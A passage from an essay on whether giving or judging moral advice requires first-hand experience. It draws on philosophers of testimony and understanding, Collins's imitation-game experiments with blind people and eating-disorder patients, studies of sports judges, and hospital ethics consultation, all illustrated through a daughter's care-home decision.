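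Other people's accounts can train attention as well. McGrath imagines Fred, a utilitarian who believes that slavery would be right if it produced more happiness than the alternatives, but changes his mind after watching *Roots*, a drama about slavery. The philosopher James Hutton added Wilma, who changes her mind by reading the book, and Barney, who watches the drama but cannot feel emotion and does not change his. Most people can think of a film or novel that affected them as *Roots* affected Fred. If Fred and Wilma now notice what they had missed, they learned it from a story, since neither had experienced slavery.

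A story contains only what its author thought to include, and a person who has been through something similar may recognise things that nobody has written down. But detailed, honest reports could probably supply much of what an inexperienced adviser lacks. The rest would improve the experienced adviser's advice, but it would not give her any right to have the daughter follow it.

### What an outcome is like to live through

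In a 2015 paper, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way. Her main example was having a first child. Nobody knows beforehand what it will be like to be their child's parent, and becoming one may also change what a person cares about. Paul concluded that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child in the way they usually imagine, by picturing each outcome and comparing how good it would be for them.

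People may need to have moved a parent into a care home to know what it is like. A daughter deciding whether to move her father does not know how it will feel to drive away while he stands at the window, or to have her evenings back. Someone who has moved a parent has that knowledge, and may be a better judge of which choice would be worse.

Paul's argument is less useful to the experienced adviser than it first seems. If a person can learn what an experience is like only by having it, the adviser cannot convey this to the daughter by describing it. The adviser can draw on the experience to form an opinion, but the daughter would have to take part of that opinion on trust.

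In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) replied to Paul that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it will be like. Suppose the daughter asks ten families how they felt a year after a similar move, and eight say they were relieved. She has learned something about how the move would probably turn out for her, even if she still cannot imagine the relief. An adviser who has never faced the choice can collect the same reports, and can draw on far more families' experiences than any one person could have.

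Such reports are flawed because families who have moved a parent into a care home want to believe that they were right. The experience may also have changed what they care about, so that they now judge the move by standards they did not have before. The parent's experience matters most, but the parent is also the hardest person to ask. Hardly any adviser has lived in a care home with dementia, so experienced and inexperienced advisers alike depend on what residents manage to say and how they behave.

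Eric Wiland has proposed a more general link between knowing what things are like and moral expertise. John Stuart Mill held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers. As McGrath explains, Wiland extends this idea to pain and suffering, arguing that people who have experienced many kinds have moral expertise because they can compare how much each matters. McGrath objects that breaking a toe and drinking fine wine would then count as moral experiences. She accepts that familiarity with pleasures and pains may be an important input to moral judgement. But a person can have a great deal of it and still judge badly, and can get much of it from others.

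### Grasping why an act is wrong

People can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats this understanding as a set of abilities. Let *p* be a true moral claim, for instance that the daughter should not simply ignore her promise, and let *q* be the reason why it is true, perhaps that her father made his plans in reliance on it. A person who understands why *p* believes both that *p* and that *q* is the reason, and in the right circumstances can:

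- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in his or her own words;
- conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probably true;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, where the facts are slightly different;
- give *q* as the right explanation on learning that *p*;
- give the right explanation in the similar case.

Sliwa retells Hills's example of Mary, who has thought hard about eating meat and tells Eleanor that it is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, and so has learned the reason, but cannot say whether it also applies to fish or to animals that live in better conditions. An adviser in Eleanor's position might rightly tell the daughter that her father's illness has released her from the promise about the care home, but be unable to judge reliably whether it has also released her from a promise to look after his dog.

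Hills holds that people acquire these abilities by practice and can seldom get them just by hearing the answer. But all six are abilities to reason and explain, so people can practise them by arguing about cases without having been in those situations. Hills's account therefore fits Collins's view quite well.

Sliwa finds Hills's account too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. She argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, which people can achieve through perception, their own experience or even testimony. Somebody may understand why sexual harassment is wrong without being able to put it into words. If Sliwa is right, experience matters more than Hills allows, though neither account makes it necessary for moral understanding.

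Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, comes closer to such a claim, arguing that victims gain a distinctive understanding of the wrong they suffered. They learn what it is like to endure the pain of making sense of their life and who they are as the victim of that wrong. To gain this understanding, they must reflect on what happened and draw from it something that applies beyond their own case.

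The more general the lesson people learn from a moral experience, the more of it they should be able to tell others. An adviser who has listened carefully to victims may lack part of what they know but still understand well enough why the act was wrong. If someone once broke a serious promise to an adviser, the adviser might better understand what the daughter's promise meant to her father. But the father may no longer remember the promise, and the adviser's experience would not show whether that makes breaking it less wrong.

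Philosophers also disagree about whether people should take moral claims on trust. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony", and thinks that a virtuous person would rarely rely on it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. *A plea for moral deference* notes that other critics call such reliance "off-putting" or "fishy". Karen Jones gives a good example in its defence. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, so he ought to believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being in any way bad. The dispute matters less for good advisers than for committees that announce a bare verdict, because advisers give reasons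 and the daughter can question them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can lead to moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential.

### The standing to advise or blame

Suppose an adviser tells the daughter that it would be wrong to break her promise, and she answers that he has never had to look after anyone. She may mean that he does not know what he is talking about, which is a complaint about the quality of his advice. Or she may mean that it is not his place to tell her, even if he is right.

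People often make the second complaint against hypocrites. If the adviser moved his own mother into a home after one difficult week, he has little standing to blame the daughter, although his opinion of her promise may be sound. Only someone who has faced the choice can have failed at it, so moral experience can take standing away as well as give it. But an adviser who has never faced the choice has no evidence that he would have done better than the daughter, which is a good reason to be slow to blame her.

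Advice requires less standing than blame, because a person who asks for advice is free to ignore it. An ethics reviewer's authority comes from being appointed, and a researcher cannot answer a sound objection by pointing out that the reviewer has never run a study.

A related worry is that people would not trust moral advice from someone who seemed unmoved by it. Bina and colleagues attribute this point to Cholbi. They reply that handling an unusual, complicated problem and behaving well day after day are different abilities, and that a person may have one without the other.

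Experience sometimes gives people a special claim to be heard. Chamberlain (2024) describes two arguments for this in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*. Borman argues that we can often learn that something is wrong only by deferring to people who say things like "that's demeaning to me". Savannah Pearlman and Elizabeth Williams argue that people outside a marginalised group have a duty to defer to its members' testimony about their marginalised experience, although other considerations can override this duty.

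If the care-home study used door sensors, and a man in the early stages of dementia said that they humiliated him, the committee should give this great weight. It would not follow that only people with dementia may judge the study, and he could not tell from his experience whether the sensors prevent accidents.

An adviser cannot acquire the standing to blame by listening to other people's stories. But he can tell the daughter what other carers have said, and she may accept it from them even if she would resent hearing it as his own view.

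### Answering for the result

Barry Barish, unlike Collins, had to answer for LIGO's design. Accountability is also why the decision about the move is the daughter's, and why a committee should have the power to refuse a study only if someone can hold it to account. This authority depends on the position a person holds now, so someone who joins the committee today must answer for today's verdict, however little moral experience she has.

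Having to answer for their decisions may also improve people's judgement. McGrath thinks people could become more reliable moral judges by seeing how their actions made others feel and how their own and other people's efforts turned out. Advisers can learn this way only if they hear what happened. A friend who once urged somebody to move a parent, and then listened to the regrets for a year, will probably ask more questions next time.

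But an adviser can call the family six months later, and a committee can ask researchers how many participants became distressed. Advisers and committees could learn most of what results can teach from such reports, though people may take a lesson less seriously when nobody holds them responsible for what happened.

Results can also mislead. If the father falls in the care home, the daughter may decide that the move was a mistake, but he might have fallen at home too. McGrath begins her paper with Lord Wotton in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, who calls experience merely the name men give to their mistakes and expects them to repeat their sins. He is too cynical, but people do sometimes make the same mistake several times.

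Having to answer for a decision can make judgement worse. People will blame a research ethics committee if a participant is harmed, but hardly anyone will complain if it refuses a useful study, so its members may learn to be too cautious.

People can answer for a decision in another sense, by giving their reasons to those it affects. Bina and colleagues regard this as a central part of moral life, and warn that without it people may fall back on dogma or paternalism. Giving reasons requires the ability to explain a judgement, which Julie lacks, but not any particular past.

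### Theory instead of experience

According to Cholbi, nearly everyone already knows that deceiving people, harming them and breaking promises are normally wrong, so a moral expert must know considerably more. Other people must also have good grounds for trusting the expert's advice. Cholbi argues that both conditions require knowledge of the correct or best moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, an expert must accept it and use it to support the advice.

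Dien Ho had argued that moral experts don't need to know which moral theory is correct, since physicists are experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, and people settle moral disputes every day without appealing to a theory. Cholbi replies that disagreement about theory does little harm in physics when the rival theories predict the same observations. But people consult a moral expert because they disagree or are unsure about particular judgements, which are the moral equivalent of observations. A moral theory must also explain why a judgement is true, not just imply it. If it is sometimes permissible to hasten a dying patient's death at the patient's request, utilitarianism offers the effect on people's welfare as the reason. Cholbi thinks people need an expert who can tell them why a judgement is true, because they seek out experts when their own reasoning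 has failed.

This counts against an adviser who sees what to do but cannot explain it. Cholbi makes this point about particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who deny that sound moral judgement depends on general principles. A particularist might know the right answer in every case and still give outsiders little reason to believe it. A theorist, by contrast, could have learned all of moral theory from books and seminars.

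Even so, Cholbi claims only that theory is necessary for an expert, and it does not seem necessary for advising the daughter. She may be stuck because she is exhausted and both choices are bad. A friend who helps her work out what she is most afraid of may help her more than a utilitarian could. Philosophers also disagree about which theory is correct, so it is hard to see how she would find one who knew. Cholbi suggests that laypeople can check whether an expert is consistent, can explain why similar cases differ and can answer simple objections, but admits that supporters of rival theories might all pass these tests.

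Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, asks less of philosophers. A "Strong Moral Expert" would know the correct moral theory and draw true conclusions from it. A "Weak Moral Expert" knows several theories that may be correct and can say what follows from each. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers are well placed to do the latter. Such an expert could point out to the daughter that if her promise lapsed when her father forgot it, promises to the dead would seem to lapse too. She could then decide whether she believed that. Such advice requires skill in argument but no special experience.

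McGrath gives an example of what theory may leave out. Maria von Herbert, an admirer of Kant, wrote to him that she felt a vast emptiness and that nothing attracted her. McGrath supposes that she had mastered Kant's moral philosophy and knew what morality requires and why. In McGrath's view, she still lacked a kind of access to morality, because things that matter morally no longer caught her attention. But von Herbert had lived and made choices like anyone else. She lacked feeling, so her case is better evidence that a judge must be able to care than that a judge must have a certain history.

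In a 2019 account described by Bina and colleagues, Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu say they think a reliable moral judge needs logical competence, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, a willingness to change opinions, a sympathetic understanding of other people's situations, and the ability to avoid bias. They do not require the judge to have settled on the correct theory or to have had any particular experience. Experience could still help with several of these requirements, especially understanding other people, but it could also introduce bias.

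### The five arguments in the care-home case

The arguments for moral experience carry different weight for an adviser, a committee and an AI judge because each works under different conditions. An adviser hears the daughter's story in whatever order she tells it and must work out what to ask. A committee starts from a written plan, and its members can notice what others have missed. An AI judge compares two finished answers and cannot ask the family anything.

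| Argument | Adviser to the daughter | Reviewer of the dementia study | AI judge of the chatbot's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters (quality of the verdict) | May never think to ask what her father feared. Detailed accounts from carers would help. | May overlook how a confused participant would show a wish to stop. Another member may see it. | Has to see why it matters that only one answer asks about the father's fears. |
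| Knowing what an outcome is like (quality) | Can collect many families' accounts of the move, but cannot convey exactly how it felt. | Needs to hear from residents and carers what distresses people after a move. | Needs similar accounts to tell whether an answer is realistic about the move. |
| Grasping why an act is wrong (quality) | Has to explain when a promise stops binding. Practice in argument can teach this. | Has to apply the same reasons consistently from one study to the next. | Has to tell a good reason for dropping the promise from a bad one, here and in many similar cases. |
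| Standing (authority) | Needs little in order to advise, because she asked, but more in order to blame her. | Gets the power to refuse from appointment. People with dementia have a special claim to be heard. | Does not address the daughter, so what matters is the developer's right to use its rankings. |
| Answering for the result (mainly authority, partly quality) | Leaves the decision with her, but can learn by asking later how it went. | Should answer for refusals as well as approvals, and find out how participants fared. | Cannot answer to the family. The developer must, and needs to find out what happened to people who followed the advice. |

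## Experiments on people who judge or speak without having practised

If people learn things from moral experience that they cannot learn from talk, those who lack it should sometimes reveal that lack in conversation, or judge worse than those who have it. This is hard to test because nearly every adult has some moral experience, but researchers have run comparable tests on experiences that some people lack completely, such as seeing colours, living with an eating disorder or performing a vault. Most of these experiments test whether people can talk as if they had the experience, and a few test whether people judge a performance better when they can do it themselves.

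### How the imitation game works

Collins adapted the imitation game from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed testing a computer's intelligence by having a judge question a hidden computer and a hidden person. Turing had based his test on a game in which a hidden man pretends to be a woman.

Collins's version has three players. Suppose researchers want to know how well hospital ethicists understand people who look after a parent with dementia. The judge would be a carer. A second carer would answer the judge's questions naturally. The third player, the pretender, would be an ethicist who answers as if he were a carer. The game then goes like this:

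1. The judge writes a question that a carer ought to answer well and an outsider badly.
2. The other two players each write an answer, and the judge sees both answers without names.
3. The judge says which answer came from the pretender, explains why, and gives a confidence level from 1 (little or no idea) to 4 (pretty sure).
4. The judge asks another question, or follows up an earlier one, until he or she is ready to stop.

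Only the judge's final verdict counts towards the score. A verdict at confidence level 3 or 4 counts as a right or a wrong guess, and anything lower counts as unsure. The identification ratio for a set of games is then:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses, including the unsure ones

If judges are right in 12 games out of 20, wrong in 4 and unsure in 4, the ratio is (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that every judge confidently identified the pretender. Subtracting the wrong guesses offsets the lucky ones, since judges who guess more readily make more of both.

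A ratio of zero means that the pretenders passed. It can occur because all the judges were unsure, or because half were confidently right and half confidently wrong. In the second case, the judges had firm ideas about how a real member of their group would answer, but those ideas did not help them tell members from pretenders.

Pretenders may also pass because the judges ask poor questions. Researchers therefore usually run the game in both directions, for instance with blind people pretending to be sighted and sighted people pretending to be blind, and compare the results.

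### Colour, pitch and sight

Collins and Evans began their experiments in 2004 with colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about colours, but people without perfect pitch seldom hear anyone discuss what it is like to have it. If talk could not make up for a missing ability, judges should catch both groups easily. Collins indicates that success instead varied with how much relevant talk people had heard. Colour-blind people passed as people who see colours more easily than people who see colours passed as colour-blind. People without perfect pitch found it harder to pass as people who have it than the other way round. The comparison separates the effect of lacking an experience from the effect of seldom hearing about it.

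In the games with blind people, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes a sighted judge who asked whether anyone could tell a tennis ball that touched the line from one that landed a millimetre or a centimetre out. A blind player replied that tennis players are seldom level with the line, and that not even a line judge could see a gap of one millimetre.

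The blind players had lost their sight in early childhood, and the judges were told to ask only about adult life, so this player could hardly have learned the answer by watching tennis. But the reply also relies on common sense about how small a millimetre is, so someone could work out much of it after very little conversation about tennis.

Blind people did less well in a later experiment. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and say their thoughts aloud. Each speaker did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind speaker, pretending to be sighted, talked about making eye contact with a driver who was about to turn. Judges then decided, one description at a time, whether each of the 32 was genuine. Some were sighted mobility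 specialists, who train blind people to get around.

The table shows how well each group of judges told genuine descriptions from pretended ones. A score of 0 means they did no better than chance. For a judge who favours neither answer, a score of 1 means being right about 69% of the time.

| Judges | Telling blind speakers from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted speakers from blind pretenders |
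|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (not clearly better than chance) |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The blind pretenders did not pass with sighted judges, although blind players had done so in the earlier games. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right about the body. Sighted people can close their eyes to get some idea of blindness, but somebody blind from birth has never seen. Seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth, whereas the blind players in the earlier games had once been able to see.

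Other explanations are possible. The blind speakers were on average twenty years older than the sighted ones, and the judges may have noticed differences of age or style. The judges were also not very accurate. Across all three groups, they were right in 59% of their decisions, when chance would have given 50%. But they could not ask their own questions, while judges in the original game typically ask six to eight. With follow-up questions they would probably have caught more pretenders.

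The mobility specialists were the participants in this experiment most like professional advisers. They had 13 years of experience on average, but they were not significantly better than the other sighted judges at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind. They did score higher, so a larger study might well find a difference. The experiment tested them only as judges, so we do not know how well they would have pretended to be blind themselves.

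People who have talked with members of another group all their lives still cannot always pass as one of them. Collins and Evans mention that, in the improved version of the game, men and women both catch pretenders of the other sex more often than they would by chance. Collins also reports that in South Africa white people understood black people much better than black people understood white people, although others had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. He thinks changing power relations may be part of the reason.

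### Collins answers as a physicist

In Collins's own test, a gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions by email to Collins and to another physicist in the field. A go-between handled the messages so that nobody could see who had written what. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

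The Physics World reviewer had objected to the ban on mathematical questions. Collins and Evans add that nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, that the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the answers, and that the judges had to concentrate on the technical content. These other restrictions are fair, because recognising a colleague's turn of phrase would not have helped a physicist judge whether Collins understood the physics.

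No judge was right, two were wrong and seven were unsure, which would give an identification ratio of −0.22. But all nine read the same answers to the same seven questions, so this was one game with nine judges. It shows that a sociologist can discuss some technical questions as a specialist would, but it is little evidence of how often other people could do the same.

Collins and Evans suggest imagining such a test, by which they mean asking oneself which questions one could not answer and whether those gaps matter for the purpose. An adviser could do this quite easily. Someone who has talked with many carers might be confident about questions on money and sleep but have no idea what a carer would say about washing her father for the first time.

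### Therapists and patients answer as each other

In *Understanding each other in the medical encounter*, Wehrens and Walters (2017) used the game in a setting much closer to moral advice. They recruited six therapists and eight outpatients, all women, at a Dutch centre for eating disorders. The therapists had treated eating disorders for between 3 and 25 years, but none had ever had one. In six games a patient was the judge and a therapist pretended to be a patient, and in six others a therapist was the judge and a patient pretended to be a therapist. The centre's director had asked for games in both directions, partly so that the staff would feel less like they were being tested. Afterwards the players discussed the games, first in separate groups and then together.

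The patients identified the therapist in two of their six games, and in both they were more unsure than sure. The therapists identified the patient in five of their six, four times with confidence. The identification ratio was therefore at least 0.5 for the therapist judges and no higher than zero for the patient judges. With only six games on each side, luck could have played a large part, and the written answers are more informative than the totals.

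The therapists were convincing about the fear of losing control. One judge asked how it feels to gain weight during treatment. The real patient wrote that she felt terrible, dirty, fat and inferior. The therapist wrote that her feelings went up and down. Sometimes she was happy because she was conquering the disorder, but mostly she was scared that the weight gain would never stop. The judge mistook the therapist for the patient, explaining that feelings about weight gain do go up and down because it is part of recovery but still frightening.

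The same judge asked what the players were afraid of on holiday or in a new place. The therapist mentioned not knowing when meals would be, who would be there, or whether there would be anything she could eat. The real patient was afraid of feeling inferior to prettier or more confident people. The judge again mistook the therapist for the patient, reasoning that an eating disorder is mainly about control and that feeling inferior only comes later.

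Wehrens and Walters suggest that therapists do well on such questions because they have heard many patients' stories, so their answers cover more sides of the experience than one patient's would. Another reason may be that patients in treatment, who have spent hours talking to therapists, have learned from them to describe an eating disorder as a matter of control. If so, the therapists' answers partly repeated an account of the illness that the judge had learned from therapists.

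An adviser who has listened to many carers could likewise know what most of them fear. But in the holiday example, the typical answer was wrong about the woman who had the disorder. A therapist who assumed she was worried about mealtimes would have sounded right to another patient but missed what was troubling the woman. To avoid this mistake with the daughter, an adviser would have to ask her what she feared, however many carers he had already talked to.

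The therapists did much worse on questions about some everyday objects. Several patients asked what looking in a mirror does to a person, and one therapist answered as though a mirror were simply useful. The patients laughed about this in the joint discussion. One explained that the mirror could influence her whole day, and that she used to look into it for a long time to find that she was too fat. The therapist admitted that the answer had not been very good.

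The therapists also struggled with a question about what had been hardest to share "from the point of view of your eating disorder", because they were not sure what the phrase referred to. One had noticed that patients in therapy say "my eating disorder", and wondered whether they meant only the eating or everything that comes with it. For the patients, the disorder was part of who they were. These therapists had listened to patients for years without becoming clear about an expression the patients used all the time. Perhaps nobody had asked, in which case more conversation might have cleared it up, as the joint discussion did for the mirror.

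The patients were worse at passing as therapists. One of them answered well when asked how to treat somebody who had been vegan for a year. She said she would find out whether the choice came from the eating disorder, and the judge began to have doubts. But most of the patients imagined therapy as following protocols. Asked how to begin a first meeting, one said that she would introduce herself and explain what would happen. The real therapist said much the same, but also wanted to put the client at ease.

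A harder question concerned a severely underweight client who needed hospital treatment but refused it. The patient wrote that she would involve the family, would not accept the client's wishes and, if necessary, would present hospital as the only option. The therapist would accept the refusal unless the client's life was in immediate danger, agree on weekly goals, and raise more intensive treatment again if there was too little progress. The judge immediately identified which answer was the patient's, because in the judge's view treatment is futile if the client does not support it.

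Being in therapy had not taught these patients how therapists work. Similarly, a friend of the daughter's who nursed her own mother knows what a carer's life is like, but she may not know how to help someone else make a decision, for which the relevant experience is having advised people.

Wehrens and Walters cite other researchers for the view that good treatment depends on the professional's understanding of what patients live through. These include Evans and Crocker, who had already used the imitation game to study chronic illness. The games support a modest version of Collins's claim, namely that people who have never had an illness can learn a good deal about living with it from those who have. But the therapists missed things that mattered to the patients.

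### Learning from talk alone

Ribeiro and Lima argued in 2016 that these experiments do not show what Collins and Evans think they do, because there was no example of anyone who had acquired interactional expertise through talk alone. Collins, for instance, had visited the gravitational-wave detectors and spent years where physicists work.

Ribeiro and Lima hold that how well people understand a practice depends on how they are immersed in it. Some only hear about it, some also see it up close, and some take part. Ribeiro had studied the training of mine operators, and he and Lima described trainees and translators who understood the talk better after visiting the site.

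Collins and Evans accept that seeing a practice helps, but deny that this makes it necessary. The trainees had not spent years in conversation before their visit, so nobody knows what talk alone could have taught them. Collins and Evans also doubt that visits teach as much as people suppose. A visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of displays, most of which Collins himself does not understand. He thinks his visits helped mainly by bringing him close to the people he needed to talk to.

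Two of Collins and Evans's examples come from large physics projects. One is Francis Halzen, who directs IceCube, a $270 million detector that uses a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole, but has never been there. Collins and Evans admit that the case is not decisive, because Halzen is a physicist and often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers were building the components.

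The other example is about TAMA, a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light scattering off the inside of the tube. Collins's host in Tokyo told him this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later repeated this to LIGO's manager, Gary Sanders, who changed his mind. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, but argues it makes no difference, since Sanders certainly had not shaken it and the description convinced him.

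The TAMA story shows that a non-physicist can pass on a technical point accurately. It is weaker evidence that talk can replace practice, because Sanders already had extensive practical experience with such machines and knew what it would mean if the output stayed the same.

The games with blind people are a better answer to Ribeiro and Lima's demand for an example, since blind players cannot have watched tennis as adults. But these players could see in early childhood, and the speakers in Arsal's experiment, most of whom had never seen, did not pass. The demand therefore remains at least partly unmet.

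They also argued that the imitation game measures the judges more than the pretenders. To catch a pretender, a judge needs to know what outsiders get wrong. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can test for this mistake by asking about traffic lights. People who see colours have had no reason to learn what colour-blind people get wrong about them, so they ask easier questions.

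Collins and Evans now agree that all three players affect the result. They point out that the colour-blind judge's trap depends on knowing how other people think, which is interactional expertise. They add that a pretender has to give plausible answers even to poor questions. Both replies are sound, but Ribeiro and Lima's point still affects how we should read the scores, because part of the difference between 86% and 13% may come from sighted judges asking worse questions than blind ones. Arsal's experiment avoids this problem because every speaker had the same task and every judge read the same descriptions.

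The two sides argued again about Madeleine, the disabled woman who learned about the world through conversation. Ribeiro and Lima describe her as a full member of society, who could be a daughter and a friend, feel loved or hated, thank people who were kind to her and give her opinion on other people's lives. Collins and Evans reply that she could only have learned about those lives by talking. Both descriptions may be correct. If so, Madeleine lacked experience of playing tennis but had plenty of moral experience. Her case therefore cannot show whether someone could learn about morality without moral experience.

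Collins and Evans also remark that criminologists can understand crime without stealing or murdering. This is a good reason not to require advisers to have done everything they advise on. But a criminologist has presumably been tempted to steal, or been angry enough to want to hurt someone, and can use those memories to make sense of what offenders say.

### Judging what one can do oneself

Experiments in sport test judging more directly, because researchers can compare a verdict with what happened or with an agreed standard. Many people in sport believe good officials must have played. Heiner Brand, then coach of the German handball team, said after a match in 2009 that only a referee who had once played could have seen a particular incident.

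*The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reviews research on this belief. In one experiment, basketball players watched free throws and predicted whether the ball would go in. They were more accurate than coaches and sports journalists who had watched a lot of basketball but had not played it. The players could also tell earlier, even before the ball had left the thrower's hand, apparently from the thrower's body movements. In another experiment, people learned unfamiliar arm and leg movements while blindfolded, and afterwards were better at recognising those movements by sight.

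These results count against the idea that watching and talking can teach everything that practice does. But the experiment tested whether people could predict a free throw a moment early, which is not what coaches and journalists do. It did not test whether they could decide, as a coach must, who should take the throw and what the player should change in training.

Gymnastics judges come closer to ethics reviewers, since their whole task is to assess what others do. In one experiment, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts on video as they performed a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could perform the skill themselves judged it better than those who could not. In a later, similar experiment with the vault, 35 judges rated 21 gymnasts. *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, by Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, reports that being able to perform the skill made no difference to the quality of the judging,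 but that judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one.

The vault experiment also recorded where the judges looked. Those who could do the vault looked at much the same things as the highly licensed judges, but paid more attention to the gymnasts' feet. So practice may teach judges where to look without improving their verdicts. Similarly, an adviser who has been through a similar decision might ask the same questions as a very experienced adviser without drawing better conclusions from the answers.

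Neither experiment compared gymnasts with people who had never done gymnastics. A judge who can no longer do a vault may have done hundreds when younger. The two results also come from different skills and fairly small groups, so the difference between them may not mean much.

Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas (2012), in *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, made a more useful comparison for Collins's purposes. They asked whether laypeople who had done gymnastics would rate it the same way as judges who had only watched it. Twenty-three judges and 23 laypeople scored handsprings on the vault. The laypeople gave lower marks on average. Their marks depended on how the movement went from beginning to end, and the judges' on particular features of it. Heinen and colleagues concluded that either doing gymnastics or watching it in the right way can help people to judge it. If they are right, practice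 is one way of learning to judge gymnastics but is not required.

Practice at judging may matter more than practice at the activity being judged. Pizzera describes a survey of 370 German officials in football, handball, ice hockey and trampoline, which compared their performance with their past experience as officials, athletes and spectators. Experience as an official best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline. In football, refereeing experience improved performance only after at least ten years. Another study found that football referees became less lenient towards the home team as they gained experience, up to about 16 years. Selection may explain some of this, because leagues are unlikely to keep bad referees for ten years.

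This suggests that having reviewed two hundred studies could be more useful to the ethics committee than having run a few. But a referee can watch a replay the same evening, while a committee that refuses the dementia study will never see what would have happened to the participants, so its decisions may be no better after two hundred reviews than after twenty.

### Passing as a practitioner and judging well

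None of these experiments tested the same people on both talking like an insider and judging well. The therapists had to sound like patients, but nobody checked whether the most convincing ones also gave the best treatment. The gymnastics judges scored a vault without being tested on whether they could talk like gymnasts. We therefore cannot say how far success in the imitation game predicts good judgement, and there are reasons to expect that some people would do well at one but not the other.

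In the question about the underweight client, the patient gave herself away by saying she would not accept a refusal of hospital treatment. Her answer showed that she did not think like the therapists at that centre, but not that she was wrong. When to override a refusal is a moral question as well as a clinical one, and a very sick person's family might agree with the patient. An imitation game would penalise an outsider who noticed a mistake the whole group was making.

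The opposite can happen too. The therapist's answer about holidays passed because it matched the judge's general beliefs about eating disorders, although it did not fit the real patient in the game. Someone who learns mainly from other people's talk may become very good at giving such answers. That helps in an imitation game, but an adviser has to notice when the person in front of them is not typical.

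A better test for advisers would use real decisions whose outcomes the researchers already know. They could recruit people who have moved a parent into a care home, and people who have never done so but have spent years around carers. Both groups would first play the imitation game. They would then read what several families had said before deciding, write down the questions they would ask, and predict what each family would be glad of or regret a year later. If the fluent people without experience predicted as well as the experienced group, that would be good evidence that talking with carers is enough to learn this part of advising.

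Foreseeing regret would still be only part of advising well. A family may regret a move that was right, or feel relieved about one that was wrong, and no replay can settle whether the move was right. Researchers can score advisers on whether they foresee the regret, but to score them on whether their advice was right, the researchers would first have to decide what the family ought to have done.

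## Studies of ethics consultants and professional ethicists

Many hospitals have ethics consultants, whom doctors, patients and relatives can ask for moral advice when they disagree about a treatment or do not know what they ought to do. Some consultants are doctors or nurses, and others are philosophers who have never treated a patient. Researchers have tested consultants' work in randomised trials, but no one has tested what friends or advice columnists say in this way.

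### What a consultant does

Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in the introduction to the essay collection *Moral Expertise*, describe a typical case. A 45-year-old man with a gangrenous leg has been refusing an amputation, and the infection now threatens his life. As he gets worse, it becomes unclear whether he can still decide for himself. His wife says he is not in his right mind and begs the surgeon to operate. His son says his father would rather die than be disabled. The nurses are uneasy about letting him die of something treatable. The surgeon cannot reach the senior doctor and asks for an ethics consultation.

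*Ethics Consults Depend on Ability to Absorb Multiple Viewpoints*, a 2023 trade press article, explains what usually happens next. The consultant finds out what has to be decided and who disagrees, then talks to each person. She might ask the patient what gives his life meaning or, if he cannot answer, ask his family what kind of person he is. Partway through, she repeats the different views aloud so that everyone knows she has heard them. At the end, she sets out the options she considers ethically acceptable and explains why, but the surgeon and the family can ignore her advice. *The nurse practitioner ethicist* describes the consultant's main goal as helping people reach a resolution rather than choosing the treatment.

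Brian Childs, an ethicist at Mercer University School of Medicine, gives an example in the 2023 article. Two junior doctors told the ethicists that a patient was clearly out of his mind, because he was in agony but refused medication. By talking with the man and listening to him, Childs learned that he belonged to the Gullah community and believed that suffering led to redemption. Childs then explained this to the doctors, whom he also had to understand well enough to see what they had missed.

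A philosopher who advises on medical ethics without medical training lacks contributory expertise in medicine, but she does have moral experience. If she advises well, this suggests only that people can give moral advice about a field without having practised in it.

### What consultants are expert in

Bioethics Today's *What is a Clinical Ethicist?* describes a debate in the late 1980s over whether clinical ethicists had to be doctors. Some critics doubt that anyone could be an expert in clinical ethics. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* summarises their reasons: ethics offers no knowledge that everyone accepts, and telling people what is right seems to conflict with respect for their autonomy. Several writers therefore want consultants only to mediate.

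In 2016 the philosopher Lisa Rasmussen argued that consultants have expertise, but not in ethics. A decision such as whether to amputate depends on the law, the family's finances and the patient's state of mind as well as on morality. Consultants are good at helping people make better decisions by considering all of these factors. They do not need to know which moral theory is correct. Rasmussen would call a decision bad if, for example, it ignored the medical facts or the patient's culture.

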